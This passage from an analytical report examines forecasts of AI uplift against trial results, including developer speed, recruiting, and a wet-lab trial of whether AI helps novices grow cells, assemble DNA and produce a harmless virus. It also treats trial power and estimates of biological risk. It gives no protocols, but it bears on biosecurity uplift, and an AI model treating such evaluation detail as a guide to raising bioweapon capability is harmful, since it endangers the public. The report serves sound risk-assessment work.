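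Two trials, one about newspaper subscriptions in Brazil and one about admissions to American nursing homes, supply 594 of Astra's 862 questions. The descriptions of both trials included pilot findings, which could have made their results easier to predict. But Vivalt weights papers equally when averaging squared errors, and leaving out every paper with pilot findings raises Astra's error only from 0.021 to 0.023.

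A more serious limit is how the test questions were selected. An initial search of the descriptions produced 14,103 questions, but most were dropped because they had no matching result in a paper. The remaining questions came from well-documented trials whose planned outcomes were reported. Trials with longer descriptions also tended to be easier to predict. A model might do much worse with a two-sentence summary of a trial that is still being designed.

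#### Trials of AI tools

Seven of the 36 papers tested AI tools, judging by their titles. They cover patent drafting, property tax appeals, mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone, tutoring with Khan Academy's chatbot, conversations to reduce loneliness, and two comparisons of how AI helps people with different skills or training. They supply 101 of the 1,459 questions. Vivalt reports no combined accuracy for these seven, so the overall error of 0.053 SD is not evidence that models can predict AI uplift.

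Models may or may not overestimate AI as people do. Their training data include many trials, from which they may have learned how small most effects are. But the data also include a great deal of enthusiastic writing about AI, and they cover the newest tools least. Vivalt has kept the forecasts and results, so an analyst could test this by comparing the errors for these seven papers with those for the other 29, though the comparison would be rough with so few papers.

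### Correcting a forecast of an AI trial

If forecasts are usually too high, readers can correct them. The Social Science Prediction Platform recommends averaging even a small number of forecasts, giving more weight to people who have been accurate before, and shrinking the result towards a realistic benchmark. Shrinking means moving a forecast part of the way towards a typical effect:

corrected forecast = m + b × (forecast − m)

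Here m is the benchmark and b is the share of the difference to keep. If the benchmark is zero, this simply multiplies the forecast by b. The ideal b is the calibration slope from many earlier trials, which Bowen does not report. The ratio of average result to average forecast can serve as a rough substitute, since it at least removes the average overestimate. This table applies several corrections to the forecasts for two AI trials, with zero as the benchmark:

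| Source of the correction | b | Novices' gain in success rate | Developers' time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 15 points | 38% |
| Fable 5's calibration slope | 0.90 | 13.5 points | 34% |
| Flu vaccinations | 0.47 | 7 points | 18% |
| 126 nudge trials | 0.32 | 4.8 points | 12% |
| Gym visits | 0.07 | 1 point | 2.5% |
| Trial result | | −1.4 points (−9.9 to 6.9) | −19% (−39% to −2%) |

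All of the corrections improve both forecasts. For the novices, the trial almost rules out the original forecast, but the correction from the 126 nudge trials would have moved it well inside the trial's interval. For the developers, no correction of this kind could have been enough, because shrinking a predicted speedup towards zero can't turn it into a slowdown.

The corrections in the table also vary widely. For three sets of forecasts about nudges, all by professionals, b ranges from 0.07 in the gym study to 0.47 in the flu study. A correction based on the flu study would therefore keep about seven times as much of a forecast as one based on the gym study. AI trials probably differ from nudge trials more than nudge trials differ from each other, and there is no obvious reason why a correction for a language model's forecasts would apply to a virologist's.

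The survey's design also affects forecasts. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* found that people give higher forecasts when they answer on a slider with a wider range. Part of a survey's overestimate may therefore come from its slider, in which case a correction based on that survey would be wrong for a survey where people type in a number, as METR's experts did.

With AI, the right benchmark also changes quickly. Suppose that someone in 2026 forecasts a time saving of 38% for experienced developers, and a reader moves that forecast halfway towards an earlier result. If the reader uses METR's first trial, in which developers took 19% more time with AI, the corrected saving is 9.5%. If the reader uses the returning developers in the second trial, who took 18% less time, it is 28%. The second trial tested newer tools but had the selection problem, and no formula can settle which trial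 to use.

Even a good correction applies to the average, which is not always what matters. A forecaster asked about dangerous skills may think that AI will probably do nothing but has a small chance of helping a great deal. Shrinking this person's best guess towards zero gives no information about that small chance. Vivalt found that between 21% and 40% of the effects in the top tenth change when effects are ranked by the top of the models' ranges instead of by their best guesses. A survey for people who worry about large effects should therefore ask for both a best guess and a range, and any correction should treat the two separately.

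## Whether the errors run in one direction

Shrinking a forecast towards zero improves it only if the forecaster expected too much. Forecasters of AI have sometimes expected too much and sometimes too little:

| What they forecast | Who forecast it | Prediction | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' working time with AI | 16 developers; 88 outside experts | 24% less; 38–39% less | 19% more | Overestimate of uplift |
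| Novices completing three laboratory tasks | 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists | 12% without AI, 27% with it | 6.6% without AI, 5.2% with it | Overestimate of uplift |
| Time AI saves on a simple task | Members of the public | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds | Overestimate of uplift |
| Job offers after AI interviews | 173 recruiters | 36% expected fewer, 49% the same, 15% more | 12% more | Underestimate of uplift |
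| Gap between people's choices after chatbot advice | 249 researchers | 82% expected a wider gap | About a fifth narrower | Too pessimistic about AI, but not a forecast of uplift |
| When a model would match top virologists on a written test | 68 experts and superforecasters | After 2030 | By April 2025 | Underestimate of the model, not of uplift |

The forecasting errors could mean that people overrate AI or that they underrate it. They could also mean that people underrate what models know but overrate what users gain from them, or that people overrate interventions of every kind.

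### People overrate AI

The forecasts about developers, novices and simple tasks all fit this explanation. Participants in the study by Yu and colleagues also overestimated how much effort AI would save them on simple tasks. They expected a reduction of 0.90 points on a seven-point scale, but the actual reduction was 0.62. This does not count as a separate case, because the same people predicted both time and effort.

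*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews evidence from software and medicine and concludes that expectations "systematically overestimate" the benefits of AI. But much of the medical evidence compares results with companies' advertising. Microsoft advertised that DAX Copilot, which listens to patient visits and drafts the doctor's notes, saves five minutes per visit. In a trial with 238 physicians, the tool had no detectable effect on the time they spent on notes (1.7% less, with an interval from 9.4% less to 5.9% more). Microsoft's figure covers more of the doctor's work than the notes, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. In another study, doctors spent only 5.3 minutes per patient on documentation before they had the tool, so saving five minutes would have meant eliminating almost all of that time. Microsoft was also selling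 the product, and its claim does not show what doctors or independent experts would have predicted.

Lobentanzer also describes a case in which people underestimated AI's help. In the trial where programmers wrote a basic web server, AI made them 56% faster, but they estimated the gain at about 35%. The developers in METR's trial thought AI had saved them 20% of their time when it had slowed them down by 19%. The two groups' estimates differ by 15 percentage points, while the measured effects differ by 75.

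If people apply one general impression of AI to every task, as the predictions for simple tasks suggested, they will overestimate uplift where AI helps little and underestimate it where AI helps a lot. The direction of the error would then depend on which tasks the researchers chose, though two trials are not enough to establish this.

If people generally overrate AI, the next trial should find less benefit than forecasters expect, even if AI does the whole job by itself. The recruiters' forecasts don't fit this explanation, because the recruiters would have predicted more job offers than were made, and they didn't. The forecasts about chatbot advice and the virology test don't fit it either.

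### People underrate AI

This explanation fits the forecasts that the first one doesn't. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives further examples from the 2022 tournament, where AI did better than forecasters expected on four benchmark questions. Parry and colleagues, who collected the forecasts for the laboratory trial, also say that benchmark scores have outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations.

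The recruiters' underestimate was small, however. The median recruiter expected no change in job offers, and the actual increase was about one percentage point, or 0.04 standard deviations. The laboratory forecasters overestimated AI's help by 0.66 standard deviations, about 18 times the recruiters' error.

The trials with the developers, the novices and the people doing simple tasks found less benefit than people expected, which is the opposite of what should happen if people generally underrate AI. But people might underrate only how fast AI improves, in which case a forecast could be too high for today's tools and too low for next year's.

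Repeating the laboratory trial would help to test whether forecasters underrate the pace of progress. After learning the first result, they expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026. If they do underrate progress, the true rate should be higher. With 77 people in the AI arm again, a true rate of 7% would produce about five successes on average. The chance of ten or more would be only about 4%, so that result would be fairly good evidence that the forecast was too low.

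### People underrate models but overrate what users gain

This explanation fits five of the six cases. Forecasters underestimated AI when it answered virology questions or conducted interviews by itself, and overestimated it when people used it to do their own work. The exception is the forecast about chatbot advice, because people talked to the chatbot themselves and its advice helped them more than the researchers expected.

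The web-server programmers are another exception, because they used AI themselves and underestimated how much it had helped. The 2025 forecast for SWE-Bench Verified is also an exception, because models working alone scored lower on that benchmark than expected.

The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys about the virology test and the laboratory trial come closest to a direct comparison, because both included biosecurity experts and superforecasters. OpenAI's o3 had matched the virologists on the test before the second survey began. Some forecasters may have heard about this and concluded that such a capable model must greatly help novices. In that case, the second error would partly be an overreaction to the first.

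#### How a model's knowledge gets lost

A model's knowledge helps only if the user asks the right question, recognises a good answer and can carry it out. If users often fail at each step, even an excellent model may make little difference.

Suppose a model gives a correct laboratory plan 90% of the time when someone describes the problem properly. Novices describe it properly 60% of the time, follow a correct plan 70% of the time when they get one, and have the manual skill to carry it out 40% of the time. If all four steps have to go right, their chance of success is:

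0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 15%

Suppose novices without AI find a correct plan online 35% of the time and have the same manual skill. Their chance of success is 0.35 × 0.4 = 14%, so uplift is only one percentage point. A forecaster who assumes that every novice will get and follow the model's best advice would predict a 36% success rate with AI (0.9 × 0.4), an uplift of 22 points.

In this example, making the model's answers perfect would raise the success rate with AI only from 15% to 17%. If follow-up questions about missing details instead led novices to give the model a proper description 90% of the time, the rate would rise to 23%. The example is too pessimistic in one respect, since novices who get nothing useful from the model could still find a plan online.

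In the medical trial described at the beginning, more of the loss came after the model's reply than before it, because many people left out relevant conditions that the model had named. The novices in the laboratory trial started with four hours of training with language models, and those in the AI arm wrote an average of 23 prompts a day. Hong and colleagues found that they still struggled to get accurate help with assembling DNA.

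PSG's recruiters still had to judge the applicants, but they did not have to write prompts or conduct the interviews, so they had fewer opportunities to lose the AI's advantage. Jabarian and Henkel found that recruiters gave less weight to the interview and more to the language test when AI had conducted the interview. Applicants interviewed by AI still got more offers.

#### A check from written biology tasks

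If manual work is a large part of the problem, AI should help novices more with written tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology questions and computer tasks. Novices in the control arm could use the internet, and those in the AI arm could also use several models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models came from the same companies and roughly the same period as those in the laboratory trial.

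Novices' accuracy was about 5% without AI and a little over 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is the ratio of the odds of a correct answer. The ratio of the two accuracy rates is about 3.5. The evidence is also weaker than the laboratory evidence, because ten people did six of the eight sets of tasks, and the researchers alternated their access to AI instead of randomizing it.

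Even on tests that involved no manual work, the novices got less from the models than they could have. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7% with AI, compared with 22.2% for experts without it. SecureBio measured o3 alone at 43.8%, though on the full test rather than the selection of questions the novices answered. On a test of molecular biology methods, novices with AI scored 25.3% and the best model alone scored 49.2%, so they could have nearly doubled their score by copying its answers.

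More than 80% of the participants with AI tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure which model to believe. Even when they were completely confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. A novice who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one may reject the good one after checking it, though checking is usually sensible.

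AI made no detectable difference on one long virology task. The researchers had given everyone the most relevant scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of AI's advantage because nobody had to search for the information. Forecasters therefore also need to know what help the control arm has.

Zhang and colleagues report no advance forecasts of uplift, so their trial does not show whether people would have expected too much or too little. Participants recorded their confidence in their answers and, after each task, estimated how long it would have taken them in the other arm. The forecasts for the laboratory trial implied that AI would multiply novices' success rate by 2.25. The gains on Zhang and colleagues' written tasks were larger than that, so it would be a mistake to generalise from the laboratory trial to all of biology.

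If people underrate models but overrate how much users gain from them, forecasters will probably overestimate uplift in the next trial where people do most of the work with AI's help, and underestimate it in a trial where AI does the whole job. They might also start to underestimate uplift in coding as agents take over more of the work and leave users with fewer steps to get wrong.

### People overrate interventions of every kind

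Forecasts of AI trials may be no worse than other forecasts. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that people overestimate the effects of social science interventions on average. In the nudge studies from the previous section, average results were between 0.07 and 0.47 times the average forecasts. The same calculation for the three overestimates of AI uplift gives:

| | Forecast benefit | Measured benefit | Measured ÷ forecast |
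|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | 55.7 seconds saved | 7.5 seconds saved | 0.13 |
| Novices in the laboratory | 15 points | −1.4 points (−9.9 to 6.9) | −0.09 (−0.66 to 0.46) |
| Developers (machine learning experts' forecast) | 38% of time saved | −19% (−39% to −2%) | −0.50 (−1.03 to −0.05) |

The result for simple tasks is within the range for nudges, and the laboratory trial's interval covers almost all of that range. Only the coding result is clearly outside it, and even that is weak evidence that forecasts of AI are unusually bad, because the nudge figures average many trials and a single nudge can also backfire.

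Some of the reasons people overestimate other interventions, such as low take-up, apply to AI too. In the trial with 238 physicians, doctors used the AI note-takers in only about a third of visits.

But people do expect more from AI than from other kinds of help. In the companion study on simple tasks, Yu and colleagues found that people expected AI to speed up 18 of the tasks but expected help from another person to speed up only five. The study didn't measure how long the tasks took with another person's help.

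This explanation does not fit the recruiters. If it were right, they would have expected AI to improve hiring more than it did. It does not apply to the virology forecast, which was about a model's test score rather than the effect of an intervention. The researchers who predicted the effects of chatbot advice are hard to classify, because they expected a change in the opposite direction from the one that occurred. Some of them may also have overestimated the size of the change.

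The next AI trial would be expected to fall short of its forecasts whether people overrate all interventions or AI in particular. A trial that gave one group AI and another group a human tutor could help distinguish these explanations. If forecasters exaggerated the benefits of both equally, their errors would not need an explanation specific to AI.

Another possible explanation is that people overrate interventions in general and underrate progress in AI models. This would explain the three overestimates of uplift and the late date for the virology test without assuming a particular blind spot about AI users. The recruiters would still be an exception.

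### How little a few cases can show

A sign test counts how many errors go in each direction and asks how often chance alone would produce so uneven a split. Suppose overestimates and underestimates of uplift are equally likely. The chance that three trials all produce errors in the same direction is:

2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25

The factor of 2 is there because three underestimates would be just as uneven as three overestimates. Here are the results for some other counts:

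| Overestimates | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 (developers, novices and simple tasks) | 0.25 |
| 3 of 4 (adding the recruiters) | 0.63 |
| 3 of 6 (adding chatbot advice and the virology test) | 1.00 |
| 5 of 5 (invented) | 0.06 |
| 6 of 6 (invented) | 0.03 |

Even five overestimates out of five would not be significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided sign test. If forecasts overestimate uplift in 80% of trials, researchers would need about 20 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias.

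Developers, economists, machine learning experts, superforecasters, virologists and members of the public all overestimated uplift. If the six groups' errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, the probability of all six erring in the same direction would be 0.03. But several of the groups were predicting the same trial, so their errors are not independent, and a single unusual result could have made all of those groups wrong.

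The sign test also ignores the size of the errors, so the recruiters' small miss counts as much as the large one for the laboratory. The virology forecast doesn't really belong in the test, because so far it could only have missed in one direction.

With so few cases, an explanation can also easily seem to fit by chance. If each case is equally likely to have or lack some irrelevant feature, such as forecasters whose names come early in the alphabet, there is a 22% chance that the feature will match the direction of the errors, or its exact opposite, in at least five of the six cases. With three such features, the chance that at least one will do so is better than even. The distinction between models and users also fits five of the six. It is more credible than an arbitrary feature because there is independent evidence of how users fail to get information that models can provide, but it still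 needs to predict new cases.

#### Forecasts that nobody hears about

People may know about these forecasts because they were wrong. If METR's trial had found the 24% saving its developers forecast, the forecast would probably have attracted little attention. A collection of well-known cases therefore tends to make forecasters look worse than they are. It also misrepresents the direction of their errors if one kind of error gets more attention. For example, a finding that AI slows programmers down may get more attention in a year when most people expect the opposite.

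METR and Active Site arranged for forecasts while their trials were still running, so a surprising result could not have prompted the decision to collect them, though it could have affected how prominently people reported them. The recruiters and the researchers who predicted the effects of chatbot advice answered after the experiments had finished, so a surprising result could in principle have been a reason to survey them.

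DellaVigna and Vivalt avoided much of this problem by analysing all 100 projects on their platform over five years, whatever the results. Researchers still chose which projects to post, and a third of the projects had no results yet. No similar record exists for AI trials.

#### Different people and changing tools

Different people made the forecasts, so a difference between two cases may come from the forecasters rather than from the AI. The recruiters had reason to worry about their jobs, and the machine learning experts worked on the technology they were judging. A better comparison would ask the same people to predict both a model's score on a written test and how well novices would do with its help.

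The tools also change between trials, so the size of a forecast's error can depend on which trial it is compared with. The developers' original forecast was 43 percentage points above the result of METR's first trial, but only six points above METR's later, less reliable estimate for the developers who returned.

If the 2025 results have made forecasters too cautious, they may underestimate uplift in the next trials even though they overestimated it before.

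## What the forecasts and results changed: trial size and estimates of biological risk

Researchers decide how many people to recruit for a trial based on how much they expect AI to help, so overestimating uplift can leave the trial too small, as happened with Active Site's laboratory trial. Its result still led some forecasters to lower their estimates of the risk of a human-caused disease outbreak, though nearly half left theirs unchanged.

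### How Active Site chose the size of its trial

A trial's power is the chance that it will find a statistically significant effect if AI really has an effect of a given size. Active Site wanted 90% power for the three core tasks together. Hong and colleagues assumed a success rate for each task, using pilot simulations:

| | Without AI, assumed | Without AI, actual | With AI, assumed | With AI, actual |
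|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing human cells | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

If success at each task were independent of success at the others, the assumed rates would give a combined success rate of 13% without AI and 31% with it. Hong and colleagues expected people who could grow cells to be better at producing the virus too, which raised the combined rates to 18.8% and 40.4%.

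The assumption about growing cells without AI was almost exactly right, but the other two tasks were far harder than expected. Hong and colleagues also expected AI to help most with assembling DNA and least with growing cells. In the trial, AI helped most with growing cells and least with assembling DNA, though chance could explain the differences.

A standard formula turns the two combined rates into a number of people:

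n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of people in each arm, p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 1.282 from the 90% power. With Active Site's rates, this gives:

n = 8.57 × (0.153 + 0.241) ÷ 0.216² = 72

A slightly more exact version of the calculation gives 75 people per arm, the number Hong and colleagues used. They tested only for a benefit from AI, and testing for harm as well would have required about 92 per arm.

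The expected difference matters most because the formula squares it. The forecasts collected by the Forecasting Research Institute would have led to much larger trials:

| Source of the assumed rates | Without AI | With AI | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site's plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 75 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 118 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 281 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 388 |

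The forecasters answered when the trial was already running, so Active Site could not have used their answers to plan it. A survey before recruitment would have shown the researchers that their plan depended on an unusually large effect, because all three sets of forecasts implied a smaller gain than the 21.6 percentage points in the plan.

### What the trial could detect

Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that, with the control arm's actual success rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, and the odds ratio is the odds with AI divided by the odds without it. In the control arm, five people succeeded and 71 failed:

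odds without AI = 5 ÷ 71 = 0.070

doubled odds = 0.141

success rate with doubled odds = 0.141 ÷ (1 + 0.141) = 12.3%

An odds ratio of 2 would raise the success rate from 6.6% to 12.3%, and an odds ratio of 3 would raise it to 17.4%. At 12.3%, nine or ten of the 77 people in the AI arm would succeed on average. But with five successes in the control arm, the AI arm needed 13 for a significant result. The trial would therefore usually have missed an effect that almost doubled the success rate. Active Site would have needed about 440 people per arm to have a 90% chance of detecting it.

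The trial was better suited to testing the forecasts. If the true rates had been 12% and 27%, it would have had roughly a 70% chance of a significant result.

Researchers can avoid relying on optimistic guesses about AI by choosing the smallest effect that would change a decision and making the trial large enough to detect it. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) uses a gain of 10 percentage points in people's ability to make a complex virus as one sign that AI has become considerably more dangerous. If 6.6% of the control arm succeeds, a trial would need about 174 people per arm for a 90% chance of detecting that gain. For the 15-point gain that Righetti mentions in METR's note, about 91 per arm would be enough. These numbers still depend on a guess about the control arm's success rate, but the first trial has made that guess much easier.

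A larger trial would be expensive, since Active Site paid participants by the hour for up to 156 hours each. The first trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti thinks capable staff are harder to find than money, because setting up the trial took four people more than a year. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies to estimate the success rates better, or longer trials to give more novices time to finish.

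### How the result changed estimates of risk

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how likely a human-caused outbreak was in 2028, counting only outbreaks that kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. The cause could be an attack or an accident. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After learning the trial's result, 65 of the forecasters answered again:

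| | Lowered | Unchanged | Raised | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 65 | 26 | 30 | 9 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| The 15 most accurate | 6 | 8 | 1 | 0.18% | 0.10% |

Parry and colleagues write in their summary that most forecasters lowered their estimates slightly, but only 40% lowered them at all. Of the 35 who changed their estimates, 26 lowered them and nine raised them. If people were equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. The trial may not be the only reason for the shift, because the forecasters had also seen each other's answers. Someone whose estimate was far above the rest might have lowered it for that reason alone. Seeing the other answers could also explain why the estimates moved closer together, so the agreement is not a sign that they became more accurate.

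The size of the fall in the median is not very precise either, because Parry and colleagues give the original median for all 77 people as 0.3% in their text but 0.2% in a chart.

#### Whether the change was too small

A fall from 0.3% to 0.2% is only a tenth of a percentage point, but it removes a third of the estimated risk. Suppose a forecaster thinks that half of the 0.3% comes from laboratory accidents, governments and trained scientists, none of which the trial tested. If the result leads this person to halve the other half, the new estimate is:

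0.15% + 0.15% ÷ 2 = 0.225%

The trial also gives only weak evidence against a moderate effect. Its results are about 2.4 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if AI doubles the odds of success, using the control rate that best fits each possibility. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now give about a 70% chance to no difference and 30% to doubled odds. The evidence is much stronger against the 27% rate that the median forecaster expected, so forecasters who had based their risk estimates on such a high rate had more reason to change them.

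The age of the models is another reason to change the risk estimates only slightly. The forecasters were estimating risk in 2028, but the trial tested models from mid-2025, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models avoid several of their mistakes. The control arm's result should stay useful for longer, because novices without AI will probably not improve as fast as the models. Fewer of these novices could do the work than most forecasters had thought, which is itself a reason to lower the estimate of risk.

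The forecasters lowered their predictions of how many novices could complete the full process of making a virus much more than they lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak. This makes sense if they think most of the risk comes from people who aren't novices, or that laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles to an attack.

People who had predicted the trial well could reasonably leave their estimate of biological risk unchanged. Doing so is harder to defend for someone who had expected a large gain from AI, unless they thought novices contributed almost nothing to the risk.

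The outcome in 2028 will be weak evidence of which estimate was better, because a forecaster who says 0.3% expects no such outbreak with 99.7% probability, and one who says 0.2% expects the same with 99.8%. Accuracy on the trial is one of the few available checks on these forecasters, and the more accurate ones gave similar answers to the rest. The most accurate group's original median was 0.18%, well within the range of the others.

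### Risk estimates that depend on a condition

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another event happens. In the earlier survey about virology, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. It then asked how this would change if AI had reached various capabilities in tests run in the first quarter of 2026. Here are some median answers from the experts in that survey and the forecasters in the later one:

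| | Condition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier survey | None | 0.3% |
| | Models match the top team of virologists on the written test | 1.5% |
| | AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| | The same, with safeguards on models and on orders of genetic material | 0.4% |
| Later survey | A 2026 repeat of the trial finds 5% success with AI | 0.3% |
| | It finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |
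| | It finds 50% success | 1.3% |

OpenAI's o3 had met the condition about the written test by April 2025. An expert who gave the median answers and learned nothing else should therefore have moved from 0.3% to 1.5%. The original 0.3% has to be an average of the risk with the condition met and the risk without it:

0.3% = c × 1.5% + (1 − c) × r

Here c is the chance that models would match the virologists in time, and r is the risk if they did not. If c was 10%, r was about 0.17%. The chance c cannot have been more than 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. This fits the experts' belief that models would not match the virologists until after 2030. The medians may come from different people, so they need not fit together exactly. Once models have matched the virologists, the lower figure r no longer applies, and an expert needs a reason to keep an estimate of 0.3%.

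#### Why the experts might not hold 1.5%

The best reason for the lower risk estimate is that the laboratory trial provided new evidence. The experts probably thought a high score on the written test would matter because a model that achieved it could help people make a virus. Novices in the AI arm had o3 and several other strong models, but only 5.2% of them completed the core tasks. In the later survey, respondents put the risk at 0.3%, rather than 1.5%, if a repeat of the trial had a 5% success rate. However, the trial tested only novices, and a model that answers virologists' questions might be more useful to someone with training.

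The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. They estimated a higher risk if models matched virologists on a written test (1.5%) than if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza (1.25%), although the second would be a far greater practical danger. Perhaps they treated a high test score as a sign that AI had become much more capable in general. The two surveys agree better about practical skill, since the other put the risk at 1.3% if half of the novices succeeded in a repeat of the trial.

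Safeguards could also lower the estimate. The experts thought that protections against misuse of models and a legal requirement to screen customers and orders for synthetic genetic material would together reduce the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about 89% of the increase over the 0.3% baseline. If the measures removed the same share of the increase from 0.3% to 1.5%, the risk would be about 0.43%. Companies had adopted at least some protections by mid-2025, since Active Site had to use versions of the models with the safety filters off. An expert who thinks some of these measures are not yet in place should expect a smaller reduction.

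The risk may also be higher than 1.5%, because models met the condition about a year before the date in the question. That gives them more time to improve before 2028 than the experts were asked to imagine.

The 1.5% was a reasonable starting point for these experts in April 2025, but the trial gives them good reason to lower it now. It does not justify a return all the way to 0.3%, because they have also learned that models improve faster than they expected. Parry and colleagues surveyed a similar group after o3's scores were public, and the median was again 0.3%, even though their question also counted outbreaks that killed fewer people but did $1 trillion of damage. The two groups were not the same people, so this does not show that anyone ignored their own earlier forecast.

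#### A condition based on practical skill

Righetti uses a condition that is closer to the laboratory trial. It requires AI to enable another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also to help plan an attack. Righetti estimates the annual risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or a very small group by combining several quantities, such as how many people could make a virus, how many would try and how many attacks would spread:

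| | Current risk | Risk if AI meets the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Median of 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

Each range is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. The ranges are so wide that the low end of Righetti's estimate if the condition is met equals the central estimate for current risk. The reviewers, six subject experts and five superforecasters, had read Righetti's analysis, so their similar answers are only partly independent support for it.

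The laboratory trial's upper limit of 6.9 points is below the required gain of 10 points. Its tasks were also simpler than making a virus from scratch. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably did not meet this condition for novices like those in the trial, even though o3 had met the written-test condition.

### Forecasts for a repeat of the trial

For a repeat of the trial with newer models, the median forecast was a success rate with AI of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2030 ranged from 8% to 15%. Nobody seems to have published such a repeat by early December 2026, and Rodriguez and colleagues were still writing about future trials in November. Zhang and colleagues found that novices did much better with AI, but on written and computer tasks rather than in a laboratory. According to Hong and colleagues, the few earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work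 had ten participants or fewer.

A repeat with 77 people in the AI arm would be a poor way to tell the two forecasts apart, because a true success rate of 7% would usually produce two to ten successes and a rate of 11% would usually produce three to 14. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 runs from 6% to 7.5%, and the only possible result in that range is five successes out of 77. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, that result would have only about an 18% chance. The range shows how much the forecasters' best guesses differed, so a result outside it would not by itself prove them wrong.

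A much larger effect would be easier to recognise. If 25% of the AI arm (about 19 people) succeeded, the 7% forecast would clearly have been too low. The forecasters have already said that they would then put the risk of an outbreak at about 0.7%, so surveying them again could show whether they changed their estimates by that much.

In METR's note, Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year, with several models in each. The results could then show how far benchmark scores can be trusted for models released between trials.
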